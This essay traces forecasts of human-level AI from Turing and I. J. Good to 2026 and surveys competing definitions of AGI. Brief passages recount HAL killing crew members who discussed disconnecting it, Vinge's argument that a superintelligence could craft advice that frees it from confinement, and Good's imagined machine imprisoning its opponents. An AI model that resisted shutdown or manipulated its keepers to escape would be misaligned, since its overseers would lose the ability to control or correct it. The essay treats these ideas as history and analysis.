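| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | by 1967 | none |
| Good, 1958 | A "really useful" artificial brain | 1978 (range 1972 to 1989) | "odds on" that it happens within 100 years |
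| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | by 1980 | none |
| Good, 1962 | Machines design better machines and science develops explosively | 1978 | "for what it is worth" |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | by 2000 | "more probable than not" |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | about 1994 | plus or minus ten years |
| Michie's poll, 1972 | Computers with adult human intelligence | 2022 (middle answer) | apparently not asked |
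| AI Futures Project, 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | 2027 | likely, barring a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | before 2028 | 35 to 65% |
| Sentinel, 2026 | Superhuman AI | about 2028 | not reported |
| Erdil, 2026 | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | before 2029 | about 20% |
| Erdil, 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | median estimate |

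### Turing's fifty years and his hundred

Turing began with how much memory a machine would need. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits. He favoured the lower ones and thought the brain probably used most of that capacity to store visual impressions. He therefore estimated that a machine would need 10<sup>9</sup> digits for the imitation game, "at any rate against a blind man". This was half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained and about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer. He thought engineers could already build a store of 10<sup>7</sup> digits, a hundredth of what he thought necessary. He saw no need for faster machines, since their parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

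His sixty programmers, at a thousand digits a day each, would fill that memory in fifty years:

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> digits

The fifty-year forecast probably came before this calculation. Turing wrote of sixty workers "working steadily through the fifty years", so he seems to have had the date already and worked out how many people it would take. With 120 people, the same calculation would give twenty-five years.

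Turing was right about the hardware, since a good home computer had about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of working memory by 2000, but no program yet met his forecast. Copeland reports that at the Loebner competition of January 2000 judges mistook people for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a person. Turing had allowed fifty years. A machine first deceived three judges in ten after 64 years, in 2014, if one accepts a chatbot posing as a thirteen-year-old, and otherwise after a little over 70, in the 2020s.

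Turing's sixty programmers would have needed about 300,000 years to write out LLaMA-3.1-405B at the 16 bits per parameter in which Meta released it. This supports his case for teaching a machine rather than programming it by hand.

Turing made his second forecast in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), which the BBC broadcast on 14 and 23 January. Max Newman supposed it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

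Copeland reconciles the two dates by pointing to different standards of success. In 1950 Turing predicted that a machine would deceive an average questioner three times in ten after five minutes. Copeland takes the later remark to mean that judges would be wrong about the machine as often as they are about a man imitating a woman. Someone could consistently expect the first in 2000 and the second after 2052. The 1950 game already allowed questions on almost any subject, so the phrase "no questions barred" does not explain the gap by itself. Turing may also have become less hopeful. In the broadcast he said that the machine he had tried to teach "learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching".

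On Copeland's reading, the 1952 forecast was too cautious by about 27 years, since questioners in 2025 did no better than chance at telling two language models from humans. But Newman said he would like to make up some of the questions himself, and he would presumably have asked harder ones than most of those questioners did.

### Good's moving date

Good gave his first estimate in December 1958 as twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means between 13 and 30 years. He weighed several considerations:

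- The human cortex has a very large number of neurons, and even a chimpanzee has almost as many. This counted against early success.
- Within ten years, electronic units might be more reliable than neurons and a million times as fast, as well as small and cheap.
- Evolution took a long time, but it is "extremely wasteful and blind", and engineers can select intelligently.
- Programs on ordinary computers had already had some limited success, and people can analyse their own conscious thought by introspection.

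These are sensible reasons to think people could build such a machine. But none of them includes a rate of progress, so they don't show whether to expect it in twenty years or forty.

Good kept to 1978 in his 1962 essay, a wait of sixteen years. By 1970 his central date was 1994, a wait of twenty-four years. An ultraintelligent machine did not arrive within any of his ranges, and AI still does not far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. Many people would say that language models qualify as the "really useful artificial brain" of his 1958 forecast, which is a weaker event, but they came more than thirty years after the end of his range. His broader prediction, that it would happen within a hundred years, has held up much better.

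Good's hardware forecast was also too early. In 1965 he wrote that large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses per second by 1980. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million, and ordinary processors reached a billion in 2000.

### What the machine would cost and what it was worth

In 1958 Good had supposed a cost of $100 million. His next estimate, in a 1962 essay, was 10<sup>8.7 ± 1.0</sup> dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. The exponent is garbled in the online scan of the essay, so this figure relies on Muehlhauser's transcription. Good explained that he put the cost so high because the cortex has ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. His estimate works out at five cents a neuron. He added that it might be too high, given the speed of future electronics.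 In principle, one component a million times as fast as a neuron could do the work of many neurons in turn.

By 1965 Good was allowing $10 for each artificial neuron, or $100 billion for a whole brain, 200 times his central figure of three years before. He valued the machine at a million times Keynes, or a "megakeynes", relying on an estimate by someone named Carter that Keynes had been worth £100,000 million or more to the world. Good doubted that anyone would invest more than a thousandth of a keynes to build the machine.

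| Quantity | In keynes | In pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the machine | 1,000,000 | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Value of Keynes | 1 | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Money likely to be available | 0.001 | 10<sup>8</sup> |

The project breaks even when the chance of success, multiplied by the value, equals the cost. The chance must therefore be at least

10<sup>8</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>−9</sup>

or one in a billion. Good's own answer is unclear. The online copy of the paper gives the chance that would justify the spending as "108", followed by a note to check the superscript, and no probability can be greater than 1. If he wrote 10<sup>−8</sup>, he was asking for an expected return of ten times the outlay.

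At the exchange rate of the time, £100 million was $280 million, enough to buy 28 million artificial neurons at ten dollars each, or about 0.3 per cent of a brain. The sum he thought realistic was therefore far too little for the machine he had just priced, and he expected even that much to be hard to raise "without first building the machine". He was too pessimistic about this, since AI companies have raised many times that sum, even after inflation, without having built such a machine.

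The bigger weakness is that the calculation counts every success as a gain, although Good had admitted that the value might be negative. Suppose a successful machine does either a megakeynes of good or a megakeynes of harm. If the chance of a good outcome is 51 per cent, the expected value of success falls to a fiftieth of a megakeynes, and the project needs a one in 20 million chance of success to break even. At 50 per cent, the expected value is zero, so no chance of success is high enough. At 49 per cent, it is negative, so a higher chance of success makes the project worse. The stakes are so large that the machine's price hardly matters compared with whether it would be safe.

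### Simon, and the computer scientists of 1972

Herbert Simon, co-author of the Logic Theorist, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the talk. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do".

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI in 1960, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But people can keep a comparative advantage even if machines are better at every job. Suppose a machine can write ten reports a day or dig two ditches, and a person can write one report or dig one ditch. The machine gives up five reports for every ditch it digs and the person gives up only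 one, so more gets done if the person digs. Simon's qualification concerns who would do the work. His claim about what machines would be *capable* of doing by 1980 was wrong.

Not everyone in the field was so hopeful. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, who estimated how long it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the number who chose each answer.

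| Answer | Number of people | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 1977 |
| 10 years | 1 | 1982 |
| 20 years | 16 | 1992 |
| 50 years | 20 | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 26 | after 2022 |

These add up to 63, so four people apparently gave no usable answer. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that little is known about the method, including whether Michie ran the poll himself. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, found that the respondents were not especially optimistic, since almost three quarters of them had not yet been proved wrong. The fifty years have since passed. The largest group, who said more than fifty years, were right, and the other 37 of the 63 were too early. The middle answer, 2022, was still a much better guide than Good's 1994 or Simon's 1980.

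Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later studied a larger collection of AI forecasts. The predicted dates were scattered widely and did not converge, and experts did no better than other people. More than a third of the forecasters expected AI 15 to 25 years after they wrote, as Good did in 1958, 1962 and 1970. A date in that range is soon enough to interest an audience, but the forecaster will seldom have to answer for it.

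*Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a note posted on Sotala's behalf, suggests that experts who choose to publish a forecast may differ from those who are asked for one. Michie's poll fits this, though it is only one case. Published forecasts are also less independent than their number implies. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of those in one collection came from early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or people the same person interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

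### The forecasts of late 2026

Current forecasts give much nearer dates. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Before that update, the most any of them gave was a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026). Erdil gave his longer estimates on 27 November in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

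Some of the disagreement arises because the forecasts are for different events. The 2027 date is for replacing AI researchers and the 2040 date is for automating all jobs, so the two do not conflict. The closest comparison is between the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 per cent for AI that beats top experts before 2028 and Erdil's 20 per cent for an explosion that produces such AI before 2029. In Good's units these differ by roughly three to nine decibans, about as much as one to three weak clues in Hut 8. Forecasters who differ by this much could still change their minds after a few months of news, as the AI Futures Project and Sentinel have just done.

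### Whether early errors count against present forecasts

Muehlhauser found one period of great optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow tasks. This history is less repetitive than people often suggest when they argue that nobody should believe the latest promise of human-level machines because AI researchers have made it so many times before.

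Some of the worst forecasts may have been misquoted. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the same article got Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". In 1977 John McCarthy said the wait would be between five and 500 years.

Good's method can be used to estimate roughly how much the genuine errors should count. Suppose the forecasters of the 1960s had a 95 per cent chance of failing if today's forecasters are unreliable, and perhaps still an 80 per cent chance if today's are reliable, because the earlier forecasters had no working systems to measure. Their failure then multiplies the odds that today's forecasters are unreliable by 0.95/0.80, or 1.19. That is 0.7 decibans, barely perceptible by Good's standard. These figures are invented, but the early failures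 are weak evidence whenever they were likely in either case. They would count for much more if today's forecasters used the same forecasting methods as Good.

Good based his forecast on the number of neurons and the speed of circuits, whereas the AI Futures Project uses measured progress in AI systems that already do much of the work its forecasts concern. It also learns of its mistakes within months, while Good had to wait decades, and quick feedback usually improves expert judgement. Its latest mistake was to underestimate how soon AI would speed up research.

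However, Good and Simon went wrong because they could not see how much work remained, and measuring progress does not remove that problem. A forecaster today may be missing an obstacle just as large as the one they missed. Muehlhauser thinks he would have found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the leading sceptic of the 1960s, persuasive at the time, but he is not confident of it.

The early record therefore supports giving wide ranges more than it supports predicting late dates. Good allowed for an error of half in 1958 and of ten years in 1970, and both ranges were far too narrow. Turing's two forecasts missed in opposite directions. Erdil's estimates leave room for both kinds of error, with a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and a median for full automation eleven years later. The AI Futures Project has made a riskier forecast, which readers will be able to check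 by the end of 2027.

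## From thinking machines to general AI

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that "AGI has arrived", meaning artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Turing and Good never used the term, but the machines they described were general in four ways. People who argue about AGI often have different kinds of generality in mind from among these four.

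### Four kinds of generality

A system can be general in one of the ways listed in the table without being general in the others. Turing's universal machine can run any program, given enough memory. A machine that wins the imitation game can converse like a person on any subject. Good's ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Turing's child machine was meant to learn, and a perfect one could learn any task.

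| Example | Runs any program | Converses like a person | Surpasses everyone at everything intellectual | Learns any task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new computer with no software | Yes, within its memory | No | No | No |
| Block's table of all conversations | No | Yes, for as long as the table lasts | No | No |
| A two-year-old child | No | Not yet | No | Most of what people can learn, in time |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

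Good's machine has all four because following rules, conversing and learning are intellectual activities. Universality, unlike the other three, concerns what a programmer can make the machine do. The Manchester Baby of 1948 was universal apart from its small memory, but nobody would call it intelligent.

How well a system performs is separate from how general it is. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic but do nothing else, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with those early models, because anyone could ask them about anything. He added that many people now use the term for superhuman machines. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about what existing systems can do.

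### How Good's idea reached later writers

Many people encountered Good's name in 1968 through *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Arthur C. Clarke wrote as a novel while he and Stanley Kubrick worked on the film. Obituaries of Good say that he advised Kubrick on computers, but not what advice he gave. The novel is better evidence of a connection because it mentions Good by name. In the story, he and Marvin Minsky show in the 1980s how neural networks can grow to suit any learning program, and the ship's computer, HAL, could easily pass Turing's test. HAL kills most of the crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it, which illustrates the trouble with relying on being able to switch a machine off. But HAL designs no successor, so the story did little to spread the idea of an intelligence explosion.

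*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA symposium, quotes Good's 1965 definition in full, including the condition that the machine be docile. Vinge thought Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. An ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also argued that nobody could safely confine such a machine. If it thought a million times as fast as its keepers, it would have nearly two years in each minute of their time to devise helpful advice that would also set it free.

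Vinge's criticism is fair to the 1965 paragraph but not to Good, who in 1970 had described a machine that replaces its operators and has its opponents imprisoned. Nothing in Vinge's essay suggests that he knew the 1970 paper, and few people did. Historians of computing noticed it because it included a short entry on a secret codebreaking machine of 1943. *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, was apparently the first article to cite it on superintelligence.

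Vinge had also reached the main idea before he quoted Good. In a 1987 book of his stories, he recalled extrapolating technology straightforwardly and finding himself "precipitated over an abyss", because he could not predict what would happen once there were minds greater than ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to work on superhuman AI, has said that this passage decided what he would do with his life. Yudkowsky later adopted the term "intelligence explosion" and credited Good with it, but he had learned the idea from Vinge.

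Another science fiction writer, John W. Campbell, had described the whole feedback loop in his 1935 story "The Machine", 23 years before Good's IBM lecture. The inhabitants of a distant planet set a thinking machine to design a better one, and as it improved itself it "advanced more and more rapidly". Good mentioned science fiction in his papers, but no evidence connects him with this story.

Vinge relied on the roboticist Hans Moravec for the trend in computer hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that machines as clever as people would threaten human existence, but that a culture has to build them to survive. His case depended on growing computer power and on competition, and did not require Good's argument.

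Good's influence is clearest in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which quotes Good's paragraph. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Good had written "all" rather than "virtually all", so a machine that wrote poor sonnets would fail his definition but could meet Bostrom's.

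Both definitions exclude what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls a "savant", a system that is superhuman in some areas and far below people in others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes how Schneider uses this concept to criticise the assumption that AI must advance in a straight line from narrow to human-level to superintelligent.

Vinge, Chalmers and Bostrom all cite Good directly on the intelligence explosion. But Campbell had the idea before Good, and Vinge seems to have reached it independently, so the present debate would probably exist even if Good had written nothing. Good's main contributions were a short, quotable argument and the idea's name.

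### The term AGI and a formula for it

The term "artificial general intelligence" has a separate history. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Legg co-wrote the 2026 paper, so it is not an independent source for his part of this history.

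The two men's definitions also differed. Gubrud meant systems that people could use in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Goertzel's book emphasised systems that could learn to solve problems they had no information about when they were created.

Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, made the emphasis on learning precise. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed psychologists' definitions and distilled them into one, an "agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula, which Legg also used in his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008):

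Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ

- **π** is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum includes every environment a computer could simulate, provided its rewards never total more than 1.
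- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment to a universal Turing machine.
- **2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>** is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. An agent scores well by finding simple patterns wherever they exist. As an example, Legg and Hutter compared the chess computer Deep Blue with a very simple learner, which keeps a table of the average reward for each action in each situation, takes the best action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. The figures in this illustration are invented.

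| Environment | K | Weight | Deep Blue's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The button that lights up pays | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.000001 | 0.125 |

The learner is far more intelligent by this measure, although it could never hold a conversation or win a game of chess.

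Legg and Hutter's formula draws more on Turing than on Good. It uses Turing's universal machine to measure how complicated each environment is, and its agents learn from rewards, as his child machine partly did. Unlike his imitation game, however, it does not use people as the standard. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score very highly, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

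Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. Legg and Hutter replied that a definition need not be a practical test. A more serious problem is that K depends on the choice of universal machine. Changing machines alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expected to be small for reasonable machines, but 20 bits change a weight by a factor of about a million. If the chosen machine had chess built in, chess might have a K of 1 and a weight of ½, and Deep Blue would score 0.5 to the simple learner's 0.125. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that this weakness is general and called the measure "entirely subjective".

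### Levels and scores

Later definitions returned to comparing machines with people. In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind that included Legg published *Levels of AGI*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they first examined nine earlier definitions and case studies, Turing's among them. They graded systems by performance and separately labelled them narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise the grades above the lowest, "Emerging":

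| Level | Performance across most tasks |
|---|---|
| Competent | Equal to the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The top level in "Levels of AGI" is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, but a system can reach it without "far" surpassing humans, as Good required. "Levels of AGI" rated AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as Virtuoso but narrow, and the language models of the time as only "Emerging AGI". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scale had just two degrees of generality and proposed five.

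*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI against the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides intelligence into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists derived from a century of intelligence tests, and gives each ability 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Turing's child machine was supposed to have this ability, so that it could keep what its teacher told it.

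*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that in such a total, strength in one ability can hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory would score 90 per cent, which sounds nearly finished. Multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root would give the same system zero, which seems too harsh. The American patient Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests.

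Burnell and colleagues, again including Legg, avoid the problem by not relying on a total. They propose testing a system on ten faculties and reporting what percentage of adults it beats in each, using a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample in every faculty. This would be difficult in practice because they found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, social understanding and awareness of one's own thinking.

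### Whether general AI already exists

In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Erika Johnson, in an article for the university, sets out their reasoning. They begin by removing requirements that no individual person meets, such as perfection or mastery of every subject. They also deny that general intelligence needs a body, giving the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They then judge models as one might judge a person, by increasingly demanding evidence:

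1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in Turing's test.
2. Expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields.
3. Revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make.

They concluded that the leading models had met the first two standards, and that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". Claude has since helped produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. This meets the third standard, at least in mathematics.

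Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that success on tests is not general intelligence. They pointed to pigeons that learned to separate photographs that showed people from those that didn't, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. Nobody infers from this that pigeons can reason abstractly. They also cited an experiment in which language models often agreed with people about how reliable news sources were, but gave confident verdicts on little evidence where people withheld judgment.

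The news experiment is a good reason to test models on unfamiliar and uncertain cases. The pigeons are less relevant because they could do only one thing, and Chen's argument relies on the range of things models can do.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accused Chen's group of redefining AGI, and cited Legg and Hutter for its original meaning. Legg and Hutter's definition supports their demand for flexibility in new environments, but not their complaint that behaviour leaves out the underlying mechanism, because its formula measures only behaviour and sets no limit on how an agent works inside. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also treated economic definitions as late distortions, although Gubrud's first recorded use of the term was about replacing human intelligence in practical operations.

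Alfredo Vannacci raised a different objection in *AI and the human mind* (2026), arguing that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the mind produces behaviour, but engineers know that a language model predicts text, and Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what it does. But by the same reasoning, people would stop being intelligent if neuroscientists ever fully explained the brain. Knowing how engineers train a model also falls far short of explaining how Claude came to suggest a new step in a proof.

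The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is many intertwined abilities rather than one thing. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) shows that, in practice, the answer depends on the definition. He used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those in *Levels of AGI* and *A Definition of AGI*, or those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. He did all the scoring himself, but the split is easy to reproduce from the definitions.

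More recent evidence narrows the gap in learning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with no instructions, so players must work out both the goal and how to reach it. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels. The organisers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, but the puzzles test something much closer to Legg and Hutter's idea than a written examination does. The difference between the two scores also shows how much a model's performance can depend on retaining its earlier reasoning.

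Chen's group are right if general intelligence means being able to converse and do expert work across many subjects. Good's standard is much higher, and no system meets it. It is still unclear whether current systems can learn any task, because solving short puzzles does not show that a model could learn an unfamiliar job over several months, as people do.

### Objections to the goal

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the whole project rested on a mistake about skill. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he observed that a strong chess player sees at once which part of the board matters, while the programs of the time counted through thousands of moves. He believed people can do this because they have a background of practical know-how that nobody can write out as rules. He argued that any rule requires judgement about when to apply it, and that a further rule for that judgement would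 require judgement too, and so on without end.

Dreyfus was right about the programs he was criticising, but his argument shows only that people cannot write down everything they know how to do. It does not limit what a machine can learn, and trained networks acquire skills that no programmer could state. He later answered that a network would need a body and needs like ours to generalise as we do. Language models have become remarkably capable without either, although a defender of Dreyfus could say that their know-how comes from billions of pages written by people who had both.

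In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson objected to building machines that imitate people, even if they work. He argued that such machines replace workers, who then lose their bargaining power, while machines that do what people cannot do make workers more valuable. He imagined an inventor in ancient Greece who automated all the work people did then, from herding sheep to making pots. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. He thought researchers, companies and governments all had too much incentive to automate, partly because taxes fall more heavily on labour than on capital.

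This is a good argument against choosing human likeness as a target for products. It applies less well to Turing, who proposed imitation as evidence of thinking, not as a commercial goal. It also doesn't show that general systems must replace people, since a firm can use the same language model to draft a lawyer's letters or to help the lawyer check them. But the distinction between replacing people and helping them is less reassuring if machines approach Good's standard. If machines were better than people at everything intellectual, there would be few mental tasks to which people could add much, so more would depend on the policies Brynjolfsson favours. Brynjolfsson also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which measures likeness to an educated adult but says it does not measure economic value.

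Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that this goal makes for worse science. They describe six traps. One is the illusion that researchers who use the same word want the same thing. Another is "generality debt", in which a developer relies on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They count eight meanings of generality in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system can do to its performance on unfamiliar data. They recommend replacing this vague goal with several specific ones.

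The best answer to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is the record of language models. By training one system on a wide range of text, developers got it to translate, program and write mathematical proofs, abilities that separate projects had pursued for decades with less success. This shows that generality can be a fruitful research direction even when nobody has defined its end point. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether AGI has arrived, and on that point the critics are right, as the statements by Huang and Brockman show.

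The most serious historical charge is that the pursuit of AGI has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make this charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They link the two through transhumanism, the movement to enhance people with technology, whose supporters include several early promoters of AGI and superintelligence.

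Good's 1962 essay directly supports part of this. Good wrote that if machines turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress would come from "specially bred men and women". He recommended an article by R. A. McConnell on breeding people of greater genius than the world had ever known. So one originator of the idea of an intelligence explosion regarded selective breeding as another way to achieve explosive progress.

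The passage is limited as evidence. Good raised breeding only as a fallback, since he doubted that machines had a ceiling. He proposed no programme, did not suggest preventing anyone from having children, and did not rank races or classes. His argument about machines does not depend on the remark, and none of the later writers discussed here is known to have drawn on it.

His main argument shares one assumption with the eugenicists, because it places a lizard, a baby and "the baby Newton" on a single scale of inborn intelligence. In proposing his child machine, Turing took the opposite view, that babies' brains start out much alike and education makes most of the difference.

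The many definitions of intelligence in Legg and Hutter's survey include one from a statement signed by 52 experts, which they describe as fairly mainstream. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote the statement in 1994, during the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, and it also makes claims about average differences in IQ between racial groups. But Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence does not involve IQ or heredity.

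This history is a reason to examine whose abilities a test of intelligence rewards, but it cannot settle whether building general AI is a good idea. Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument that does not depend on this history. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what loads it must carry, but nobody can list everything that a machine meant for every task will have to do. Developers can therefore test it only on a sample of tasks, and the more general the machine is, the less any sample can show about its safety.
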